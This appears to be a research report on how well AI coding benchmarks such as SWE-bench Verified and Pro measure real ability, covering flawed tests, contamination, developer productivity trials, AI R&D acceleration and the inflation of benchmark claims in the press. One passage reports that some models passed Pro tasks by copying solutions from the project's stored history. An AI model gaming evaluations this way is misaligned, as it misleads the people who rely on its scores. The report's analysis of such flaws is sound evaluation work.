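A high score on such tasks demonstrates a narrower range of skills than the term "software engineering" suggests. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) note that nearly half of the tasks come from Django and that 87% are bug fixes. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the project could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. Those estimates may be optimistic, since four tasks in the "under 15 minutes" group took engineers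 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Still, most of the tasks are small and well described, and involve little design work.

The score also depends on the scaffold. Brand and Denain report that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. They still thought near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects by themselves. That ability is useful, but it is much narrower than the ability to do a programmer's job.

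### Flawed tests and memorised answers

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown. It describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

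The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In a task from the code-checking tool Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A model can fix the bug and still fail because it chose another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that wasn't in the task description. One such task came from a human pull request that fixed three issues in the mathematics library SymPy. The task description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

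The 59.4% figure is easy to misread as a share of the whole benchmark. The audited tasks made up only 27.6% of it, and OpenAI had picked them because o3 struggled with them. The calculation for the full set is

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 flawed tasks, and 82 / 500 ≈ 16%.

OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved consistently. Their tests must therefore accept at least some correct answers, though they may also accept wrong ones. So 16% is a reasonable estimate of the share of tasks that are unfairly hard, but only a minimum for the share with any kind of fault. If no model could solve any of the 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, barely above the 80.9% that models had already reached.

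OpenAI also looked for contamination by having its model GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to see what they had memorized about each task. Given a fragment of the Django login issue, GPT-5.2 produced the human fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another task word for word. Given only the identification number of a third task, Gemini 3 Flash gave details of its description and solution. The original study had found little sign of contamination in 2023, when most models did about equally well on older and newer issues.

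Overly strict tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel out. A model that has memorized the human solution can also reproduce the unstated details that an overly strict test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, it used memorized Django release notes to supply a setting that the tests required but the issue never clearly requested. Overly strict tests therefore lower scores most for models that haven't been trained on the answers, which can distort rankings as well as scores.

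OpenAI's examples show that models had memorised some answers, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since Anthropic's models had led on this benchmark for most of its history. The faults are still real, and anyone can check one by comparing the Pylint issue with its tests.

Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that only 5–10% of the tasks were flawed. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave about 6% of the benchmark, and also applying it to tasks that only one or two systems had solved gave 10%. OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it checked more tasks, used more reviewers for each, and found faults more often. In late 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labelled the benchmark "Flawed" but still gave the 5–10% estimate.

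On either estimate, most of the tasks are usable, so the benchmark could show that models had improved enormously since 2023, when the best model solved about 2% of the original set. It was much less suitable for ranking two models that scored around 80%, one percentage point apart.

### Five months of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It said that Pro was imperfect but seemed less affected by contamination. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks. The most common problem was that tests were too lenient, and many barely checked the feature that the task asked for. In one case, the project's code had contained a bug, and the benchmark had copied tests that treated the buggy behaviour as correct.

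The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then described a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Of these, AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro in July 2026, five months after making it.

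Some of these faults make a task harder. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified a single space while the hidden test required two. But harder tasks alone can't explain the results. The best model's score of 80.3% means it solved about 587 tasks, while the stricter review left only 482 sound ones. It must therefore have passed at least 105 tasks that the engineers considered broken, or at least 56 by the agents' count.

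Lenient tests account for some of these passes. The engineers said weak testing was the main fault in about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents said so for about 30. The remaining passes may have come from lucky guesses about unstated requirements, from memory, or from cheating. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro in June because some models were copying the solution from the project's stored history. This kind of cheating can be prevented by deleting the later history, as Epoch AI does before running SWE-bench Verified.

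Replacing Pro also changed the ranking. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in Artificial Analysis's index. Once Artificial Analysis replaced Pro, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, putting it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. OpenAI again benefited from abandoning a benchmark, and Ganhotra complains that it never published its verdicts on individual tasks for others to check. But the LessWrong post had reached a similar conclusion months earlier, when OpenAI was still recommending Pro.

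### Would maintainers accept the code?

Even a perfect set of tests would miss some of what maintainers look for. They may reject working code because it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or will cause trouble later. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how much this matters. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted each one or asked for changes, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

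The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions and accepted 68%, although all of them had gone into the real projects. Maintainers evidently disagree with each other, or with their projects' past decisions. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% acceptable solutions would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below it. These figures imply that slightly under 60% of the models' attempts passed the tests, while about 23% satisfied a maintainer, or about a third after the adjustment. Maintainers rejected some attempts for style, but they rejected others for failing to fix the issue or for breaking other code, which the tests should have caught.

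The size of the gap is uncertain. With only 47 human solutions, the margin of error on the 68% is about 13 points either way, and METR's margin for the gap doesn't account for this uncertainty. The maintainers also reviewed old issues without the automated checks they normally use. But METR told them not to mark code down for lacking new tests, which probably helped the models.

METR explicitly doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. METR also says that its study isn't a fair contest between AI and people, and that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models. What it rules out is reading a score of 60% as meaning that a model can resolve 60% of a project's issues unaided. (Whether its code saves programmers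 time is a separate question, which needs trials at work.)

The maintainers also reviewed a few solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found an acceptable solution for only one issue. This is a useful check on OpenAI's audit because, even if many tests can reject good code, most of the code that failed in this small sample was unacceptable.

Newer models write better code, and benchmark designers have begun to test for more of what maintainers want. In October 2026, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *FrontierCode 2.0*. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks and marking criteria for projects they maintain. A solution scores zero if it fails an essential criterion. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

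These scores don't mean that maintainers would reject more than half of the models' everyday work. Cognition chose large, difficult tasks and left some requirements unstated to see whether models would work them out. Its standard may also be higher than that of real projects. In 80% of the tasks, its reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, so some of those human-written changes might lose marks too.

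### Does skill at fixing issues carry over?

A developer can also raise a SWE-bench score by training a model on similar tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this makes the model better at programming or only at that kind of task. It takes seven small, publicly available models that other groups had trained on records of AI agents resolving issues, and compares each with the model it was built from.

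Shibaev and colleagues tested all the models on Django, the project that supplies the most tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models had to write a missing function from its description, finish a half-written function, or repair a broken one. The researchers also used LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest-style problems. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by two of the original models and three of those built from them.

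| Small model | SWE-bench Verified | Write | Finish | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (original) | 7.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 | 28.2 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 40.2 | 66.6 | 55.2 | 40.1 | 25.2 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | 37.2 | 66.6 | 48.8 | 13.9 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-32B (original) | 23.0 | 67.4 | 43.5 | 46.8 | 61.0 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | 42.2 | 67.7 | 44.3 | 51.3 | 60.1 |

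The extra training raised all seven models' SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 points. On the other four tests, scores fell in 18 of 28 comparisons. Many of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, so the results are better evidence that the gains didn't carry over than that the training made the models worse overall.

Some of the large drops had little to do with programming ability. About 47% of the new failures on Django tasks were due to formatting, often because the model wrapped its code in the commands an agent would use and the marking software couldn't read it. The Django tests also gave the models no tools. When Shibaev and colleagues put SWE-agent-LM-32B and its original model into an agent scaffold with ten steps to write each missing function, the trained model solved 39.6% and the original solved 8.6%. The training had taught the model to work as an agent, a skill that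 a simple request for a function doesn't use.

This experiment provides little evidence about the large general models that people usually mean when they discuss AI and programming. Companies train those models on a much wider range of material, and Shibaev and colleagues didn't test how SWE-bench-style training affects them. The researchers did run several of these models on the same Django tasks to check that the tasks were solvable. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88% of the writing tasks, 77% of the finishing tasks and 78% of the repairs, and GPT-5 did about as well. Each company's newer or larger models mostly did better, as they do on other benchmarks. For these models, high SWE-bench scores did go together with skill at other Django tasks, although they may have memorized some of the Django code, which has been public since 2022.

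## Have higher coding scores made software work faster?

Better coding models might help a programmer finish a task sooner, a team release more working software each month, or an AI laboratory improve its models faster. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because writing code is only part of a programmer's job and programming is only part of a laboratory's work.

### METR's trial of early 2025

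The best-known evidence on individual programmers is a randomised controlled trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, in which 16 developers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use generative AI. If they could, they chose their own tools, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. If not, they could still use a search engine.

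The trial measured the change in working time,

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

and S came out at +19%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers had expected to need 76 minutes with it, but they needed 119. Even after the trial, they believed that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes. Experts in economics and machine learning had also forecast large savings, of 39% and 38%.

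Earlier studies had mostly found that AI helped. In one, programmers finished 56% faster, but they were writing a very basic web server, which is unlike most software work and probably similar to code in the models' training data. Others counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise without anyone getting more done. Becker and colleagues avoided both problems by using real tasks and defining them before randomly choosing which ones allowed AI.

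The slowdown was barely statistically significant, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The developers were also an unusual group. Someone who has worked on a project for five years already knows where most things are, so an AI tool probably helps them less than it would help a newcomer. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five, and many of the likely causes were specific to this setting. They wrote that the result didn't imply that AI was useless in other settings, or that future models wouldn't speed up these same developers.

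### The follow-up that developers didn't want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks in February.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
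| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest a speed-up, but both margins of error include zero. METR also distrusted the data, because more developers now refused to take part in a trial that would make them do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

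A trial can miss a large benefit if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. Over all ten, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will find no effect.

METR therefore thought its estimates were probably lower bounds, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will help with most. The first trial showed that developers badly misjudged the average effect, but someone can be too optimistic about AI in general and still know which tasks suit it. METR's view is plausible, but it rests largely on interviews and surveys, and METR called its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any increase.

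Agents had also made time harder to measure. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on something else while they waited, so they didn't know how many hours to report for either.

### How people retold the two trials

The first result was easy to inflate. The abstract of the 2025 study includes the words "AI tooling slowed developers down", although Becker and colleagues elsewhere limited this finding to experienced developers in the study's setting. According to Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, many people thought the study suggested or even demonstrated that the gains programmers reported from AI were perhaps illusory. But a gain can be real even if developers overestimate it. The general claim that AI slows programmers down also omits that the study tested early-2025 tools with expert developers on mature projects they already knew.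 By February 2026, METR itself thought AI was probably speeding up developers like these.

On LessWrong, the commenter wunan cited "the METR downlift study" as a reason to doubt reports from a later model's heaviest users that it had doubled their productivity. This was a more reasonable use of the trial, because wunan relied on the finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. But the size of that error in early 2025 is a poor guide to its size with much better tools.

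The second trial had the opposite problem. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, corrects claims that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. That figure came from only 10 of the 57 developers, its margin of error included zero, and METR had warned against relying on it. It was also a reduction in time per task, which would mean finishing about 22% more tasks per hour. The post itself exaggerates a little when it says developers "won't work without" AI, since METR thought its selection problems affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

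### More code, but not as much more software

Even if every programmer writes code faster, a company may not release more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied this using records from January 2021 to March 2026 from 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering teams' work. The records cover about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings.

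Chen and Stratton couldn't assign AI tools to firms at random, so they used differences in when firms adopted them. For each tool, they compared the change in a firm's work after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that hadn't yet adopted it. If code output rose by 35% at the adopters and 5% at the others, for example, they would attribute about 30 points to the tool. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed similarly without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots took, which is plausible. But if firms tended to adopt AI just as they were about to expand, the estimated effect of AI would include that expansion.

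They looked separately at assistants, which suggest code as a programmer works, and agents, which can carry out longer tasks semi-autonomously.

| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Completed issues and projects | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

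The last row is the closest to finished software, because firms normally mark an issue as resolved once the code is in use. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. That is much less than the 30% rise in code, but agents may still have raised output, and a gain of several percent across a whole firm would be valuable. Chen and Stratton found no sign that firms were completing larger issues instead of more of them. They also found no significant change in employment. For agents, they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff, but their estimate for engineers was too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

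The averages may understate the effect on heavy users, because a firm counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers rarely use the tools. This could explain a small effect on code, but not why output rose less than code did. Chen and Stratton trace the gap for agents to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This fits METR's finding that project maintainers would reject many AI-written fixes that pass a benchmark's tests.

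Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, similarly found that gains from AI shrank between writing code and releasing software. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage didn't rise. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. A value this far below 1 means that extra AI-written code is a poor substitute for human work such as review, so a firm needs more of both to produce much more software.

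A blog post about *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share P of the total time gets faster by a factor s, and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/s).

Suppose a team spends 100 hours on a new feature, with 30 hours on writing code, 20 on review, and 50 on deciding what to build, testing it and releasing it. If AI doubles the speed of writing code, the total falls to 85 hours and the team is about 18% faster. If review then takes 30 hours instead of 20, because there is more code and more of it needs correcting, the total is 95 hours and the team is only about 5% faster. Even if AI wrote the code instantly and review still took 20 hours, the team would be only about 43% faster.

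The bottleneck may not last. Researchers quoted in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* expect better AI to help with later stages too, and firms can also reorganise their work. The data end in March 2026, so they don't cover models released since.

### Comparing two models on one task

Faster coding also changes which tasks programmers choose to do. METR distinguishes between the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks, and the gain in the value of the work. Suppose a chart would take five hours to make by hand but takes half an hour with AI, a tenfold speed-up. If the chart is worth only one hour of the programmer's time, they would not have made it by hand, and AI has gained them the equivalent of half an hour.

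Giving everyone the same task avoids this problem and stops people from withholding the tasks that suit AI best. METR's November 2026 research note, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, describes a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

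This is a large improvement from one model to another, but it doesn't measure how much AI helps compared with no AI, because nobody worked without it. It also comes from one task with an unusually clear goal. A program's running time is easy to measure, so an AI model can try many changes and keep the ones that make the program faster. It couldn't do that as easily when deciding what a product should look like.

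### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI companies are a special case, because they have the newest models before anyone else and their work is largely programming and experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people answer such questions unreliably.

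METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment in detail.

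The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. From October 2025, its models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

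An estimate of how fast research is moving can therefore have the same weaknesses as benchmark scores. The index covers tasks that a computer can grade, and METR was unsure how far the acceleration extended to messier work. Chan and Huamani (2026) began their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by saying that Anthropic was "developing" its systems about twice as quickly, and gave the narrower claim later.

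Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR's judgment is still more credible than a company's statement about itself, because METR took no payment and was open about the redactions.

The speed-up has also been understated. In August, Anthropic publicly said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed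 that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Some outside forecasts were also too low. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons step by step that a doubling of progress would imply a much larger gain for individual researchers. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

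Models improve because companies find better methods and because they train with more computing power. If the growth in training compute doesn't speed up, better methods have to arrive more than twice as fast to double overall progress, and Cotra assumes two to three times as fast. Finding those methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and only the researchers get faster,

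speed-up in finding methods = √(speed-up of researchers),

so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten, because new methods get harder to find as the easier ones run out. By the same formula, making researchers ten times as fast would make better methods arrive only about three times as fast, and overall progress would speed up by less than that.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. This matches the calculation but doesn't strongly confirm it, because such reports have been unreliable and the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. An earlier Redwood Research post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, calls even a fourfold gain very unlikely, if that means AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

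Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about its own work. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), states that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI is automating some components while humans remain involved. In November, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in its growing capabilities.

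The two statements may be compatible. If better methods are getting harder to find, AI could contribute a great deal just by keeping progress at its old pace. A company can also release models more often by making each update smaller, without improving them faster. But Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview and gave no rate of progress, so the remark is weaker evidence about the laboratory's speed than the October finding.

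## How do claims change between the paper, the press release and the news?

A claim can become broader at any step between a test and a headline. The reading test that programs from Alibaba and Microsoft passed in January 2018 is a good example because the original paper, the companies' statements and the headlines are all on record.

### A lead of a fraction of a point

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks, wrote the questions (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, *SQuAD*, 2016). Every answer is a run of words in the paragraph, so a program can find the answer without having to write one. For example, one paragraph mentions water that "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

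SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the share of answers identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and somebody selects "movement of the monsoon trough", the exact match score is zero, but F1 is 0.67, because the answer has both right words and two extra ones.

The human score came from the same crowdworkers who helped build the dataset. At least two more people answered each test question, for $9 an hour and at a suggested pace of 24 seconds per question. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second answer to each question as the human attempt and marked it against the others. The score therefore measures how often hurried crowdworkers select exactly the same words. Most mismatches involved inessential words, as with the monsoon trough, rather than disagreement about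 the answer.

In the 2016 paper, the human exact match score was 77.0%. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives the score the companies had to beat as 82.304, with an F1 of 91.221. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported 82.44 for Alibaba's program and 82.650 for Microsoft's, which are leads of 0.136 and 0.346 points. The test set contains about a tenth of the articles, so it probably has around 10,000 questions, and the leads amount to roughly 14 and 35 questions. With that many questions, the human score has a margin of error of about three quarters of a point either way.

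### From "exact match" to millions of jobs

Alibaba's news site, Alizila, was precise about the measure. Its article *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension* gave both exact match scores, though not the program's F1, which penalises people less for harmless differences in wording. But it also quoted Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, on "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension".

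Researchers use "reading comprehension" to name a task in which a program answers questions about a passage, but everyone else takes it to mean understanding what one reads. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to such names in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, an essay about a later headline in *Nature*. She calls them "wishful mnemonics" because they describe what a dataset's creators hope it tests. Luo's statement was roughly true of the task but false in the ordinary sense of the words, so a journalist could inflate the claim just by repeating it.

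Microsoft was more careful, announcing that its AI could answer questions about a document "as well as a human". The announcement named the task and claimed only to match people, although the "document" was just a paragraph. Fox Business' headline, *Microsoft Created AI That Reads Just as Well as Humans*, didn't mention answering questions. Fortune's headline compared the AI with "you" instead of the crowdworkers, but its article gave all three scores.

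The claim about jobs also came partly from Alibaba, although nobody had tested the programs at any job. *Computers are getting better than humans at reading* (2018), a CNN story carried by the local station WTKR, reported that Luo expected a significant number of workers to lose their jobs to machines. Newsweek's headline, preserved in Georgia Tech's *Robots Can Now Read Better Than Humans*, included the words "millions of jobs at risk". Tracy also wrote of millions in *Robots make history by defeating humans in a reading test*.

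Two weeks later, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact rejected CNN's headline. In Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg says that the human evaluation was meant to assess the quality of the dataset, "not the humans' abilities". When asked for the home of the Scottish Parliament, one person answered "Edinburgh" and two named the building, which lowered the human score although everyone had understood the passage.

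Goldberg is right about what the score can support, but Rajpurkar and colleagues, who created the dataset, had encouraged the comparison. They wrote that they collected the extra answers partly "to get an indication of human performance", and in their abstract they contrasted the human F1 with their own program's. The paper describes the weak human baseline in full, but the number was easy to repeat without the description.

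### What a distracting sentence revealed

Six months before the headlines, Jia and Liang (2017), two Stanford researchers, had shown in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* that good SQuAD scores could depend on matching words. They ended each passage with an added sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. Their software altered the question, for instance by swapping names and numbers for similar ones, and combined it with a fake answer of the right type to make a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

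According to one passage, John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. A program asked to name the quarterback who was 38 in that game correctly chose Elway. Jia and Liang then added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had "jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the program chose Dean instead.

Across 16 programs, the average F1 fell from 75% to 36%. That drop slightly overstates the gap between programs and people, because Jia and Liang tried up to five added sentences per question and kept whichever lowered the program's score most. When they instead added one sentence chosen at random, the programs averaged about 47%, while people's score fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%.

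Jia and Liang tested earlier programs, so their results don't show how far the scores of Alibaba's and Microsoft's programs would have fallen. But an article in The Verge, accessed through Downes.ca, described both as relying on pattern matching. Liang, who helped create SQuAD, explained that a program asked when someone was born may just look for dates. Jianfeng Gao of Microsoft pointed out that its program had named the wrong player as having the most interceptions because it didn't treat seven as more than four.

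Programs had still made real progress, since the best one in the 2016 paper had an exact match score of 40.4%, less than half of what the leaders reached in January 2018. The task wasn't trivial either, as about 14% of sampled questions required combining information from several sentences. According to *Question Answering Survey* (2021), the dataset's second version added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs don't answer, so a program could no longer assume that some phrase in the paragraph must be right.

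### A coding model that was "winning"

Shibaev and colleagues trace how the scores of another Alibaba model, the large programming model Qwen3-Coder, went through a similar chain in 2025. The developers' blog post gave results on eight coding-related tasks, five of which involved resolving issues, much like SWE-bench. The developers summarized these results as "exceptional performance in both coding and agentic tasks". Another company then announced on its blog that Chinese models "aren't just competing—they're winning", citing Qwen3-Coder's score of 67% on SWE-bench against 54.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

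The developers' summary presented results on mostly one kind of task as results on coding in general. The second blog presented one model's lead over one rival as a lead for a country's AI industry. That lead depended on the choice of rival, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier American model, had already reached about 70% with a custom scaffold. Shibaev and colleagues find each step understandable on its own. They offer the chain as an illustration, so it can't show how often such inflation happens. They leave the public's role in it to sociologists.

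### Counting exaggeration in health news

Researchers have measured such changes most carefully in health news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers and 668 news stories. They checked whether the releases and stories gave more direct advice than the papers, turned correlations into causes, or applied results from animals to people.

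| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, if the release did | News stories containing it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Correlation presented as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

By these rates, roughly 70% to 85% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release. For causal claims, Sumner and colleagues report that the odds of exaggeration in the news were 20 times higher when the release exaggerated. The share of stories that exaggerated was about four and a half times as high, at 81% compared with 18%. The odds figure is larger because odds compare stories that exaggerate with stories that don't.

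The pattern doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration. A press officer and a journalist who never saw the release could both overstate a tempting result in the same way. Sumner and colleagues think the releases probably matter because, according to other research, they are the main source of science news. They hold the scientists mostly responsible, who normally help draft the releases and approve them.

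Exaggerated press releases didn't clearly get more coverage. Journalists covered 59% of the releases with exaggerated advice and 52% of the others, a difference that could be chance. But the gap was also about seven points for each of the other two kinds of exaggeration, and the margins of error allow for a benefit of more than 20 points, so the study is only weak evidence that exaggerating doesn't increase coverage.

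Later press releases seem to have been more careful, at least about causal claims. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that such overstatements fell after the 2014 study, though the timing alone can't show that the study was responsible.

All of these rates compare claims with the paper, so they miss any exaggeration in the paper itself. Sumner and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Yavchitz and colleagues of "spin", wording that makes a trial's results look better than they are. Only four of 41 news stories introduced spin when the paper's abstract had none. AI research has at least some of the same problem. In Nagendran and colleagues' review of medical imaging, most abstracts described AI as at least comparable to clinicians, although most of the studies were at high risk of bias. Their conclusions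 may still be true, but the abstracts gave readers little warning of that risk.

### Which scores AI companies choose to publish

The health studies don't fully apply to AI, because a company often builds the model, runs the tests and writes the announcement, sometimes without a peer-reviewed paper to compare it with. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) therefore studied the announcements themselves. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, they recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025.

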